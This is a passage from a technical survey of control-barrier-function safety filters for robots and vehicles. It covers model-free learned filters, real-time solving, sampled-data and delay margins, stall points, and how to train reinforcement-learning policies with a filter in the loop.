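*Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems under Faults and Attacks* (Zhang, Li and Clark) later extended the approach to nonlinear systems and to actuator failures. An actuator failure changes g, and therefore the set of states from which the machine can stay safe, so redundant sensors alone cannot solve the problem. *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) combined fault-tolerant estimation and control for vehicles that sense their surroundings with laser scanners.

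*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) drops the requirement that the trustworthy sensors determine a single state. For linear systems, past measurements still narrow the state to a set of candidates, and the filter chooses an action that is safe for all of them. The method splits the reconstruction of these candidates into smaller problems so that the filter can do it while the machine runs. A safe action exists only if the certified set allows for this ambiguity, so engineers must check the set against the possible sensor failures before deployment.

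## Building a filter from data when no model is available

All the methods described so far for handling model error start from a model, but some systems don't have a usable one. A soft robotic limb is hard to model because it bends along its whole length, and an engineer may not have access to the equations in a commercial simulator. For such systems, researchers have tried to learn the filter directly from recorded behaviour.

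A barrier h scores only states, so the filter needs f and g to determine how each candidate action would change h, even if h itself came from data. Scoring the state and action together removes this need. Let Q(x, u) be the lowest value that the constraint function c will reach if the machine applies u for one control step and then acts as safely as possible. Q is the Hamilton–Jacobi value function V with the first action fixed. If Q(x, u) is non-negative, the machine can still stay safe after u.

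The car is 4.6 m from the wall and moving toward it at 6 m/s, with a control step of 0.1 s. Full braking scores 0.1 m, coasting scores −0.5 m and accelerating at 2 m/s² scores −0.8 m. A filter that has these scores can reject coasting and accelerating without using an equation of motion.

Reinforcement learning already has algorithms for learning Q-functions from recorded transitions. A Q-function takes a state and an action as input, and a transition consists of a state, the action applied there and the state that followed.

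### A Q-learning filter

The simplest design leaves the learning algorithm almost unchanged. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) defines a reward for staying safe and learns its Q-function. The filter passes a proposed action if its Q-value is above a threshold and replaces it otherwise.

A simplified reward shows why a threshold can work. Suppose the car earns 1 for every step before a crash, and each later reward counts 1 per cent less than the one before. A car that never crashes earns 100. A car that is moving at up to 6 m/s and can no longer stop will hit the wall within 1.5 seconds, or 15 steps, so it earns at most about 14. Any threshold between 14 and 100 separates safe actions from unsafe ones, and a threshold of 57 would tolerate errors of up to 43 in the learned values. Slow failures are harder to detect. If a machine that can no longer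 avoid failure survives for 300 steps, it earns 95, only 5 less than one that never fails.

Such a threshold always works when the values are exact, but a trained network only approximates them, and training alone does not ensure that the errors stay small enough for the threshold to work. Sue and colleagues supported their own threshold with a theoretical analysis and tested the filter on a simulated double integrator (a system like the car), a simulated steered vehicle and a real soft limb.

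*Safety with Agency*, a Princeton project on AI-assisted motorsport, also learns a state–action value from black-box interaction, but puts it into a discrete-time barrier condition. The project page describes the result as the first fully model-free CBF filter that its developers know of.

### Shaping the function so that filtering stays convex

Finding the nearest safe action can be hard when Q is a general neural network. The set of actions with Q ≥ 0 may have holes or separate pieces, so a solver can stop at a poor solution. Ordinary barriers have the same problem in discrete time, because the next state is usually a nonlinear function of the action.

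He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *State-Action Control Barrier Functions*, avoid this by restricting the shape of Q. They define a state-action barrier as a function Q paired with a set of states inside the constraint set. Every state in the set must have an allowed action with Q ≥ 0, and every such action must lead back into the set. If h is a valid barrier, its value at the next state is a state-action barrier. With safe values positive, their network has the form

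Q(x, u) = q₁(x) + q₂(x)u − uᵀQ₃(x)u

where the matrix Q₃ is positive semidefinite. The three terms can depend on the state in any way, but in each state the permitted actions form a convex set. The filter therefore solves a convex quadratic problem, though its constraint can be curved, unlike the flat one in the CBF-QP. The disadvantage is that this form cannot fit every function of the action, so the error may be larger.

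To allow for that error, He and colleagues train on a barrier with a margin λ, which means that from every certified state, some action must have a true Q of at least λ. Suppose the network's error never exceeds Δ, and the filter accepts only actions whose predicted Q is at least λ − Δ. The action with a true Q of at least λ meets this threshold, so the program is feasible. Any accepted action has a true Q of at least λ − 2Δ, so the system stays safe if Δ ≤ λ/2.

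He and colleagues tested this on a pendulum between elastic walls, from 551 starting states near the edge of the certified set. A network trained to imitate a planning controller was safe for 63.5 per cent of them. Adding an ordinary neural barrier left that figure unchanged. The quadratic state-action barrier raised it to 70 per cent without the reserve and to 100 per cent with the reserve, at about 1 ms per step. An unrestricted network with the same reserve reached 96.9 per cent and took about twice as long. They attribute the shortfall to the solver, which did not always find the best action.

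This version of the filter needs no model while the machine runs, but training it requires one because its labels come from an optimisation that looks seven steps ahead using known dynamics.

### Learning a state-action barrier from transitions

He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Safety*, remove the model from training too. They also give up the quadratic shape for their neural barriers, so their filter solves a general nonlinear program. They propose three ways to obtain Q, which differ in what the engineer must already have:

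- With a known barrier h, the training label for each transition is the smaller of c(x) and h(x⁺)/ρ. Here x⁺ is the recorded next state, and ρ is the fraction of h that one step must preserve.
- With a safe but perhaps overcautious controller, the engineer trains Q on that controller's runs. The certified set cannot be larger than the region where the controller is safe.
- With transitions alone, reinforcement learning looks for a function that satisfies Q(x, u) = min{c(x), max over u′ of Q(x⁺, u′)}.

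The last equation has many solutions. If c is never below −100, the constant Q = −100 satisfies it but certifies no states. He et al. prove that any solution that certifies at least one state is a valid state-action barrier, and they add a term to the loss that favours solutions with larger certified sets.

A trained network satisfies none of these conditions exactly. He and colleagues therefore adapt input-to-state safety into what they call error-to-state safety, which treats the learning error as the disturbance. Suppose the network differs from the true Q of the first scheme by at most ε everywhere, and let

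e = 2ρε/(1 − ρ)

The filter accepts actions that the network scores at −(e + ε) or more. From any state with h ≥ −e, the best action has a true score of at least −e, so the network scores it at −(e + ε) or more and the program is feasible. Any accepted action has a true score of at least −(e + 2ε). The next value of h is at least ρ times that score, so it is at least −ρ(e + 2ε), which equals −e. A system that starts in the set h ≥ −e therefore never leaves it. If the engineer tightened the constraint by e before training, the system never violates the original constraint.

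The size of e depends heavily on ρ. An error of 1 cm requires a margin of 2 cm when ρ = 0.5 and 18 cm when ρ = 0.9. The proof also requires that some action can raise h when h is slightly negative, which rules out the car's stopping-distance barrier.

He and colleagues prove a similar guarantee under learning error for the scheme that uses a safe controller, but not for the reinforcement learning scheme, the only one that needs just transitions. The reinforcement learning scheme corresponds to ρ = 1, where the margin becomes infinite. Its equation also has no discounting to shrink errors from one update to the next, so the learning error may be unbounded.

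The simulated test used a vehicle with four state variables and two actions, driving to a target among four round obstacles. For the scheme with a safe controller, the conditions held at all training samples with ε = 0.083. He and colleagues had tightened the constraint by 0.2, more than the 0.184 margin that this ε requires. Between the samples, the conditions hold only with high probability.

The main comparison was between the reinforcement-learning version, chosen because its certified set was larger, and a filter built by first fitting a neural model of the vehicle and then learning an ordinary barrier from that model. Each policy started from the same 141 states, which both filters classified as safe.

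| Policy | Safe runs without a filter | With a fitted model and barrier | With the state-action barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers to the target, ignores obstacles | 58.2% | 79.4% | 100% |
| Steers to the target, repelled by obstacles | 81.6% | 80.9% | 100% |
| RL policy, no penalty for violations | 70.9% | 79.4% | 96.5% |
| RL policy, penalty for violations | 82.3% | 89.4% | 100% |

He and colleagues suggest that errors in the fitted model and in its barrier compound. That is plausible, but the barrier was also computed over a horizon of only 20 steps, which may have made it too permissive. The 96.5 per cent corresponds to five unsafe runs that started from states the state-action barrier had certified as safe, so the trained network or the nonlinear solver must have failed in those runs. The filtered policies took 2.2–2.6 ms per step.

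### Deep QP Safety Filter

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, keep the ordinary CBF-QP and learn the numbers that go into it. They assume that the machine is control-affine, but not that anyone knows f or g. One network estimates the value V(x), and the other estimates how fast V changes under each action:

dV/dt ≈ a(x)u − (max over allowed u′ of a(x)u′) + b(x)

Here a(x) replaces L_g V, and b(x) is the best rate that any allowed action can achieve. For the car at 6 m/s, exact learning would give a = −1.5 and b = 0. The maximum is 6, reached at full braking, so the rate is −1.5u − 6, as the model gave. With V = 5.5 and α(V) = V, the filter again limits the action to at most −0.33 m/s².

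The data can come from any policy, including an unsafe one, because the learning target corrects for the recorded action. Suppose the car starts at 10 m and 6 m/s and accelerates at +2 m/s² for 0.1 s, and V drops from 5.5 to about 4.6. The second network estimates that the choice of action caused a drop of 0.9, and adding this back to 4.6 gives the correct value of 5.5 for the starting state.

Kim and Kim also discount the future so that repeated updates converge. With a discount rate λ and a measurement interval δt, each update multiplies the largest error by at most e^(−λδt). In their experiments, training reduces λ to bring the discounted safety value closer to the true one, which raises this factor from about 0.90 to 0.9999. The discounted value becomes more accurate in principle, but the updates then pull the networks towards it only very weakly.

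The convergence proofs also treat the two functions separately. The value converges if the correction for the action is fixed, and the derivatives converge if the value is fixed, but both networks change together during training. Kim and Kim use slowly updated copies of the networks to keep the targets nearly fixed, which is standard practice in RL but does not extend the proofs to the joint process. The proofs also do not bound the error of networks trained on finite data.

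On a double integrator, the learned functions matched the analytic solution at four measurement intervals between 0.005 and 0.1 s. In a million filter calls per system, Kim and Kim found no infeasible programs on the double integrator or two balancing tasks, but 0.23 per cent were infeasible on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When the program is infeasible, the filter applies the action that raises the estimated value fastest.

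These counts are weak evidence of safety. The largest value that the left side of the constraint can take is b(x) + α(V(x)), and both terms come from the networks. If the value network wrongly outputs a positive V in a state where a crash is unavoidable, the program can still be feasible. Failures during training are better evidence. On Hopper and a double pendulum, policies trained with the filter failed far less often than those trained with standard RL, a penalty method or an earlier learned filter, but they still failed before the networks had converged.

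When Hopper's foot strikes the ground, its state changes abruptly, which violates the smoothness assumed in the theory. Kim and Kim take the good results on Hopper as a sign that the assumptions are adequate in practice. They defend the control-affine assumption by arguing that most machines respond linearly to forces and torques. For other machines, they suggest treating the action as part of the state and its rate of change as the new action.

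### How much of the model remains in the data

A filter trained this way has to learn where failure becomes unavoidable, so its data must include states close to failure or beyond it. He et al. accept that collecting such data will "inevitably" violate constraints, which may rule the method out for real machines that must stay safe while learning. They propose using a simulator instead, but add that the gap between simulation and reality needs further analysis. A simulator is itself a model of the dynamics. Its advantages are that it can include contacts and other effects that would be awkward in a CBF-QP, and that the engineer doesn't need to know its equations. But its errors are absorbed into the learned Q, so there is no separate error term that the filter could bound.

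Scoring actions as well as states also takes more data. For the pendulum, He and colleagues sampled a grid with 40 points along each of three dimensions, two for the state and one for the action. This gave 64,000 samples, some of which they discarded. The vehicle has six dimensions, so a grid with 40 points per dimension would need about four billion samples. They used one million random samples instead, equivalent to 10 points per dimension. A drone with 12 state variables and four actions has 16 dimensions.

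For one restricted class of systems, He and colleagues obtain a valid state-action barrier from data by convex optimisation, without a learned approximation. The next state must be a linear function of the action, the state and some known nonlinear terms, and the recorded data must be varied enough. In a simplified vehicle example, 20 time steps of data sufficed. Under those conditions, however, the data determine the coefficients of the dynamics uniquely, so the engineer could calculate the model from the same records, although the method doesn't require writing it down.

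Proving that a trained filter is safe also requires the dynamics. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, point out that training with a discount does not by itself produce a valid filter. Their verifier checks that every accepted action leads to a state with another acceptable action, and computing that next state requires f. Using a network that multiplies separate state and action features, they verified filters for four small systems. On the double integrator, the size of the safe set fell from 0.78 after fine-tuning to 0.53 after verification. With an ordinary network, the verified set was empty on all four systems.

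*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses RL to learn the coefficients of a quadratic program that plans several steps ahead. Its safety certificate covers only linear systems and contains the matrices A and B that define the dynamics. Yin, Lu and colleagues report good performance when the solver stops after only about ten iterations, which makes the filter fast, but the certificate does not cover this case because it assumes that the solver runs until it converges.

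A learned Q also has no parameter that the engineer can correct when the machine changes. With healthy brakes, full braking from 4.6 m and 6 m/s scores 0.1 m. If the brakes wear to three quarters of their strength, the learned score is still 0.1 m, but the car hits the wall at 2.9 m/s. An engineer with a model can change one number in g and recompute the barrier, but without one has to record new transitions with the worn brakes, including some that end at the wall, and retrain the filter.

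## Computing the correction in real time

A safety filter has to return a new action many times a second while the machine keeps moving. An action that arrives late, or that was computed for a state the machine has already left, can be unsafe even if the barrier is valid and the model is exact.

### The control cycle and its deadline

In each control cycle, the computer estimates the state from sensor readings, and the policy proposes an action. The filter then evaluates h and its gradient, computes L_f h and L_g h, solves the CBF-QP and sends the result to the actuators. All of this must finish within one control period, which is 10 ms at 100 updates per second. A car at 6 m/s travels 6 cm in that time.

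Whether the filter meets this deadline depends on its longest solve time. Suppose a solver takes 1 ms on average but 15 ms once in 10,000 calls. At 100 updates per second, it misses the deadline about once every 100 seconds, even though its average is a tenth of the 10 ms allowed. After a miss, the actuators usually keep applying the previous action, which may be the one the filter was about to correct.

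General-purpose solvers such as OSQP have variable solve times because they improve an estimate step by step until its error is below a tolerance. The number of steps depends on the coefficients of the program, which change with the state. Capping the number of steps limits the time, but an action returned early may violate a constraint.

Solvers are hard to certify for aircraft. Mestres and colleagues point out that a solver in the flight control loop needs certification for every possible flight scenario, and that it can miss its update period or make numerical errors. Test flights can establish a solver's usual run time, but not a maximum for every combination of state, proposed action and active limits.

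### A formula for each set of active constraints

With one barrier and no input limits, a closed formula replaces the solver. In December 2025, Mestres and colleagues extended this approach to any number of constraints. Write constraint i as B_i u + c_i ≥ 0, where B_i is L_g h_i and c_i is L_f h_i + α(h_i). Input limits have the same form. A constraint is active if the best action meets it with equality. If we know which constraints are active, we can stack their rows into a matrix B and a column c, and compute

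λ = −(BBᵀ)⁻¹(Bu_p + c)

u = u_p + Bᵀλ

The formula is correct for a guessed set of active constraints if the rows of B are linearly independent, no entry of λ is negative, and u satisfies the other constraints. These tests take far less computation than solving the program from scratch.

Suppose a robot's action is its velocity, and it has one wall 0.5 m to its right and another 0.3 m ahead. With α(h) = h, it may move right at up to 0.5 m/s and forward at up to 0.3 m/s. If the policy proposes 1 m/s right and 0.1 m/s forward, only the right wall is active, and the formula cuts the rightward speed to 0.5 m/s. If the policy then proposes 1 m/s in both directions, guessing that only the right wall is still active gives 0.5 m/s right and 1 m/s forward. The forward speed is over its limit, so the guess fails, and a new search finds that both walls are active.

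The active constraints divide the states into regions, with one formula in each. Because the state changes continuously, the system usually stays in a region for many steps. The filter of Mestres and colleagues therefore tries the previous active set first and runs a full search only if that set fails the tests. The search can use a solver, a trained classifier, or enumeration, which tries active sets one by one.

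In a simulation of an aircraft's roll and yaw, the filter ran a full search in only 8 of 3,000 steps. Here the search enumerated small active sets, so the flight loop contained no iterative solver. In another simulation, three quadrotors flew among 16 obstacles, with 54 barrier constraints and 18 input limits. The filter called the solver OSQP in 112 of 2,000 steps and ran 6.74 times faster on average than a filter that called it at every step.

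That speed-up does not shorten the worst case, because when the active set changes, the quadrotor filter has to test the old set and then solve the program anyway. Its control period must still allow time for the solver. Enumerating the possible active sets has a known maximum time, but that maximum is short only for small problems. If the active constraints are independent, they cannot outnumber the action components, so ten constraints on two action components give at most 56 sets to try. The quadrotor problem has 72 constraints and nine action components, which give nearly 100 billion.

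Mestres and colleagues compared enumeration with OSQP on random programs, 500 for each combination of sizes. Enumeration was faster with many action components and few constraints, and OSQP was faster in the opposite case.

Solve time also limits training. In a navigation task with 4,096 parallel simulated environments, their method shortened each training iteration considerably, and it saved more time as the number of obstacles grew. CBF-RL, which they used for training, had previously allowed only one barrier because solving a quadratic program at every training step took too long.

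For some linear systems, a safety filter can solve the CBF-QP exactly without a search. In the systems Mousavi and colleagues study, if the distance it minimizes is weighted suitably, the filter only has to clip each restricted combination of action components to its permitted interval. This takes a fixed number of operations, but the constraints determine the weighting, so the designer has less freedom to choose which corrections to penalize more heavily.

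### Holding an action between updates

A digital controller applies a zero-order hold, which keeps the action constant between updates, so the barrier condition can be met at one update and fail before the next.

Suppose the car's filter uses α(h) = 10h and updates every 0.1 s. At s = 5.4 m and v = 6 m/s, the margin h is 0.9 m, and the condition is −6 − 1.5u + 9 ≥ 0, or u ≤ 2. The filter therefore accepts a proposed acceleration of +2 m/s². After 0.1 s the car is moving at 6.2 m/s with a gap of 4.79 m, but it needs 4.805 m to stop, so h is −0.015 m. Even if the car brakes fully from then on, it hits the wall at about 0.35 m/s. A filter that updated continuously would have started reducing the acceleration immediately.

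Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, calculate how much margin the hold requires. Let T be the control period, and suppose that the second derivative of h never falls below −η during it. If h starts at h₀ and changes at the initial rate d₀, then after a time τ

h(τ) ≥ h₀ + τd₀ − ½ητ²

Their filter requires

d₀ ≥ −(γ/T)h₀ + ½ηT

where γ is between 0 and 1. Substituting this into the first inequality gives

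h(τ) ≥ (1 − γτ/T)h₀ + ½ητ(T − τ)

Neither term is negative between τ = 0 and τ = T, so h stays at or above zero for the whole period. The new condition is still linear in the action, so the filter remains a quadratic program.

For the approaching car, the second derivative of h is −(u + u²/4). This is lowest at −8 for actions between −4 and 4, so η = 8. With T = 0.1 s and γ = 1, the rate function is still 10h, and the added margin is 0.4 m/s. The limit on u at 5.4 m falls from 2 to 1.73, and h after one period is 0.028 instead of −0.015.

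At the next update, however, the condition requires h to rise at 0.12 m/s, which no braking can achieve. Full braking keeps h constant, so the car is still safe, but the program is infeasible. Breeden and colleagues avoid this by requiring the best allowed action to exceed the ordinary barrier condition by a reserve of at least m throughout the certified set, with a gain no larger than γ/T and T at most 2m/η. The stopping-distance barrier doesn't meet this requirement because it has no reserve on its boundary.

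Adding a time headway, a gap proportional to speed, gives h = s − 0.1v − v²/8. Full braking then makes h rise at 0.4 m/s, and 2m/η is exactly 0.1 s. The car's headway therefore has to be at least as long as its control period. At 6 m/s, a 0.1 s headway adds 0.6 m to the required gap.

Earlier methods gave much larger margins because they bounded how far the state could move in one period and then assumed that the barrier condition changed as fast as possible over that distance. Breeden and colleagues compared four methods on a vehicle steering around an obstacle with a radius of 10 units. The table gives the smallest margin in h that each method allows near the boundary.

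| Basis of the margin | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 | T = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, error bound exponential in T | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 |
| Error bound linear in T | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| Largest change in the barrier condition | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.0053 |
| Second derivative of h | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

The last margin shrinks with the square of the time between updates, T, so updating ten times as often makes it 100 times smaller. In a corridor 0.3 units wide, the vehicles that used this margin got through and the others stopped.

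A fast controller can come close to the original guarantee even without an added margin. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) shows that for any tolerated violation d, a small enough hold error keeps the system in the set h ≥ −d. The car's 1.5 cm violation is an example of such a violation.

A backup filter must also account for the hold in its rollout. In *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020) simulate a backup policy that also holds each action for a full period. The resulting certified set is control-invariant for a controller with the same period, whereas a rollout with continuous updates could predict a return that the real controller cannot carry out.

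### Conditions on the next sample

The filter could instead apply the discrete-time barrier condition to the predicted next state:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now)

This can make the program non-convex, because the next value of h is generally not linear in the action.

Suppose, for example, that the robot 2 m from the centre of the pillar, which has a radius of 1 m, updates its action only once a second. If it moves towards the pillar at 2 m/s and left or right at 2 m/s, it ends up 2 m from the centre on that side. Both actions satisfy the condition for any γ, but their average, 2 m/s straight ahead, takes the robot to the centre of the pillar. The permitted actions surround a hole of forbidden ones, so a solver has to choose a side and may settle on the worse one. The continuous-time condition avoids this by replacing the curved edge of the hole with a straight line.

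The discrete condition also doesn't cover the robot's path between samples. At 4 m/s straight ahead, the robot would be 2 m past the pillar's centre at the next sample, so the filter would accept an action that drives it through the pillar.

The program remains convex for some systems. For the approaching car, the next value of h is a concave quadratic function of u, so the permitted actions form an interval. For other systems, the condition of Breeden and colleagues amounts to a linear approximation of the discrete condition, with ½ηT added to cover the error.

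*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) keeps the nonlinear prediction and adds a margin that guarantees safety between samples too. This method needs no relative degree, because an action held for a whole period can affect the next value of h even if it does not appear in the first derivative. The car's gap after 0.1 s depends on the acceleration, but each extra m/s² changes it by only 5 mm. If h were the raw gap, the filter would therefore still be infeasible when a fast car comes close to the wall.

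### Commands that take effect late

Computation, communication and actuators all add delay. Suppose the car has been coasting at 6 m/s, the gap is 10 m, and the brakes respond 0.2 s after a command. The filter with α(h) = h would normally allow u ≤ −0.33. But when the command takes effect, the gap will be 8.8 m and h will be 4.3 m, so the correct limit is −1.13.

Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, compute this future state from the measured state and the commands already sent, and apply the barrier condition there. With an exact model and a known delay, the predicted state behaves like that of a system without delay, so the usual safety proof applies to it. The proof can't cover the first delay interval because the filter cannot change commands already sent, so the commands pending at the start must already be safe.

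The filter designed by Kiss and colleagues treats the action as part of the state and chooses the action's rate of change, so the input limits become a second barrier. The two barriers can conflict only where they push the action in opposite directions, and a formula in their paper tests for this.

Kiss and colleagues simulated a car at 20 m/s, 105 m behind another travelling at 14 m/s, with a delay of 1.2 s. A filter that ignored the delay violated both the safe distance and the acceleration limit. With prediction, the car braked exactly as it would have without a delay, but 1.2 s after each command. When the filter assumed a delay of only 0.6 s, the car violated the safe distance again. Adding a margin, largest near the boundary, kept the car within both limits. They leave hardware tests with online delay estimation to future work.

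### When corrections jump

The safety theorem requires a Lipschitz continuous controller. In *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) note that the corrected action need not be Lipschitz continuous if L_g h can be zero.

For the original car barrier, L_g h = −v/4, which is zero when the car is at rest. With α(h) = h, the acceleration limit is u ≤ 4(h/v − 1). As the car comes to rest at the wall, h and v both approach zero, and the limit depends on their ratio. It is −4 if h is zero, 0 if h equals v, and 4 if h is twice v. A tiny measurement error can therefore switch the filter between full braking and full acceleration. If the car is at rest against the wall, every action satisfies the condition, and the filter would let the policy drive into the wall.

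The headway barrier fixes this as well. Its L_g h is −(0.1 + v/4), which is never zero while the car is stopped or moving forwards, so the limit approaches zero along every path to that point. More generally, the correction from a single barrier is continuous if, at every certified state, some action strictly satisfies the condition. For several barriers, Mestres and colleagues prove that the correction is continuous if the program is always feasible and the rows of the active constraints are linearly independent. If two active rows are almost parallel, BBᵀ is nearly singular, and a small change in the state can cause a large change in the correction.

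### How a correction can stall a robot

Even a continuous and exact correction can stop a robot short of its goal, as happened when the goal was directly behind the pillar. Suppose a point robot's goal is at (3, 0) and a circular obstacle of radius 1 is centered at the origin. The action is the robot's velocity, and the policy proposes the vector from the robot to the goal. At (−1, 0), on the obstacle's left edge, the policy proposes (4, 0), and the filter adds a correction of (−4, 0), which stops the robot.

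Control theorists call such a point an undesired equilibrium. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a filter can create one only on the boundary h = 0, at a point where the proposed motion and the correction cancel. Its location does not depend on the rate function α or on which barrier the engineer uses to describe the same set. Tuning α therefore changes how fast the robot reaches the equilibrium but can't remove it.

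This stall point is a saddle, which attracts the robot along one line and repels it to either side. At an angle θ from the stall point, the filtered robot slides along the edge at 3 sin θ metres per second. If it starts 1 mm to one side, it is a metre away after about 2.3 seconds. On a real robot, sensor noise or a small push would usually be enough to free it.

With a different policy, the same kind of point can be stable, so that nearby trajectories converge to it and stay there. In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) combine a barrier with a control Lyapunov function, which decreases towards the goal. They show that a stall point is stable if the function's contours curve more sharply there than the obstacle's edge does.

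Their example has the goal at the origin and an obstacle of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3). A policy that follows the same Lyapunov function proposes the velocity (−6x, −y), which corrects sideways errors six times as strongly as errors in height. At the top of the obstacle, (0, 4.5), the policy proposes moving straight down and the filter stops the robot. If the robot is a small distance x to one side, the slope of the obstacle turns the downward command into outward sliding at 3x, but the policy pulls inwards at 6x, so the robot returns to the top. If the policy corrected both errors equally, the inward pull would be only x, and the robot would slide off.

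This policy also creates two saddles, about 66 degrees round the obstacle on either side of the top. A robot on the edge between the two saddles slides back to the top, which is a stable stall point. This total of three stall points is consistent with a result that Mestres, Chen and colleagues prove for one bounded obstacle in the plane. The number k of stall points is odd, with (k + 1)/2 saddles and (k − 1)/2 stable points, so a single stall point is always a saddle. The result assumes that the unfiltered controller reaches the goal from every start and that each stall point is either stable or a saddle.

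The robot can also miss the goal without stopping. In one of their three-dimensional examples, it circles forever on the surface of a spherical obstacle, whatever the choice of α. In another, every point on a section of the boundary is a stall point. They also show that for any linear system with fewer actuators than state variables, there is some safe set in which every controller lets certain trajectories grow without limit.

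### Getting the robot moving again

For a bounded obstacle, no continuous controller that depends only on the current state can safely bring the robot to its goal from every starting point. Some starting points lead round the left side and others round the right, and a robot that starts on the boundary between the two groups goes neither way. At best, the only equilibria away from the goal are saddle points, so the robot reaches the goal from almost every starting point.

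Reis and colleagues avoid this limit with a controller that stores a rotation of the Lyapunov function and updates it as the robot moves. The robot stalls when the function's downhill direction lines up with the obstacle's normal, so they add a barrier that prevents this alignment. In their simulations, all the trajectories that had ended at the stall point reached the goal. Their theorem requires enough actuators to push every state variable independently. Tan and Dimarogonas point out that it also assumes the enlarged program is feasible instead of proving it.

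Tan and Dimarogonas study programs that relax the Lyapunov condition so that the barrier condition can be satisfied. These programs can also stall a robot well inside the certified set. Tan and Dimarogonas instead start from a nominal controller and compute only the correction to it. This removes all the undesired interior stall points and one type on the boundary, without further assumptions about feasibility. Other boundary stalls can remain. In one of their examples, a robot above a round obstacle stops at the top of the obstacle, whatever the penalty on the relaxation.

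Mestres, Chen and colleagues show that a steep enough α(h) = ah rules out endless loops in the plane, and keeps trajectories bounded when the obstacle is bounded. However, a larger a delays the filter's corrections, which makes it more dangerous to hold the control input fixed between updates. They also propose choosing a certified set that the nominal controller never tries to leave, so the filter never has to intervene. Both results assume that the nominal controller reaches the goal from every start without the filter. Engineers can seldom prove this for a learned policy, but they can search the boundary for points where the policy's proposed action and the filter's correction cancel, and push the simulated robot slightly to each side to see whether it escapes.

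## Deciding whether to train the policy with the filter

A policy trained without a filter learns to control a machine that carries out every command. Adding a filter changes the effect of some commands, so the policy may keep proposing the same forbidden action while the filter keeps correcting it, which can make the machine move jerkily or stall. Training with the filter in place can prevent some of this, but engineers must also decide how the learning algorithm treats each correction and whether to keep the filter on after training.

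### Adding the filter only at deployment

The simplest option is to train the policy as usual and add the filter afterward. During training, the algorithm records the actions that the machine carried out, and the filter does not affect the gradient, which is the direction in which the algorithm changes the policy's parameters to raise the return. The filter's guarantee holds at deployment under its usual conditions, because it does not depend on how the policy was trained. But the machine has no protection during training, so training usually has to take place in simulation.

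Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how much this mismatch reduced the return on a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor. It had five seconds to fly a figure of eight, and the position limits were 5 per cent tighter than the path, so no safe policy could follow it exactly. A policy trained with no filter and no penalty for violations earned 222.1 out of a possible 250 when run without the filter, and 200.2 with it. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because the policy had earned part of its return by flying outside the limits. But a policy trained with the filter earned 214.1 under the same filter, recovering well over half of the loss. The paper's filter plans 20 steps ahead instead of solving a CBF-QP, but the training methods work with either.

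### Which action the algorithm records

With a filter in the training loop, every step has two actions, the one the policy proposes and the one the filter applies. When the example car is 10 m from the wall at 6 m/s, the policy may propose +2 m/s² and the filter may apply −0.33 m/s².

On-policy algorithms, such as PPO, learn only from the current policy's choices. They make a recorded action more or less likely according to how well it turned out, so they have to record +2, the action the policy chose. The filter then counts as part of the environment, and the algorithm in effect learns to drive a car that brakes lightly when asked to accelerate. Off-policy algorithms can learn from any controller's actions, so they can record either +2 or the filter's action, −0.33. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe recording −0.33 as treating the filter as an expert whose actions the algorithm can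 learn from.

The alternative is to treat the filter as the last layer of the policy. The algorithm then records the executed action, so its critic, the network that estimates the return from each state and action, is trained only on safe actions. The algorithm therefore has to filter every proposed action before the critic evaluates it.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, prove that both arrangements have the same best achievable return. In both, the agent proposes an action, the filter corrects it, and the machine moves to the next state. The arrangements differ only in whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. For some algorithms, this makes no difference to training. A2C, for example, samples its actions from a learned distribution and has a critic that scores only states, so its updates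 are identical in both arrangements. The updates differ for algorithms with deterministic policies, which improve the policy by following the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action.

### When many proposals lead to one correction

At 10 m and 6 m/s, the filter turns every proposal above −0.33 into −0.33. Proposals of +0.5, +2 and +4 therefore lead to the same next state and the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this "action aliasing".

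If the filter is part of the environment, an accurate critic gives the same value to all proposals above −0.33. When the best action is to brake at −2, a policy that proposes +2 gets no gradient toward it, because a slightly lower proposal has the same value.

If the filter is part of the policy, the critic scores the executed action, and its slope at −0.33 does show that harder braking would help. But that slope has to pass back through the filter to reach the policy. Differentiating the closed-form solution of the CBF-QP, with one active constraint, gives

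∂u/∂u_p = I − (L_g h)ᵀ(L_g h) / ‖L_g h‖²

where I is the identity matrix. This matrix deletes the part of the gradient that points along L_g h and keeps the rest. For the robot beside the pillar, the policy can still learn how fast to move sideways, but it learns nothing about its speed towards the pillar. The car has only one action, so its whole gradient vanishes. The same happens to a robot in a corner, where two constraints fix both components of its velocity.

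The loss is usually worse when the filter is part of the policy, because the matrix removes that component of the gradient exactly in every update. When the filter is part of the environment, the learned critic is never perfectly flat, and its errors can leave enough slope for the policy to improve. Markgraf and colleagues compared the two arrangements using TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy, on a pendulum, a drone in a vertical plane, a building's energy system and a robot steering round obstacles. Treating the filter as part of the environment gave clearly better results on every task except the pendulum, where differentiating through the filter did slightly better. On the harder tasks, several runs that differentiated through the filter never converged.

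### Penalising corrections

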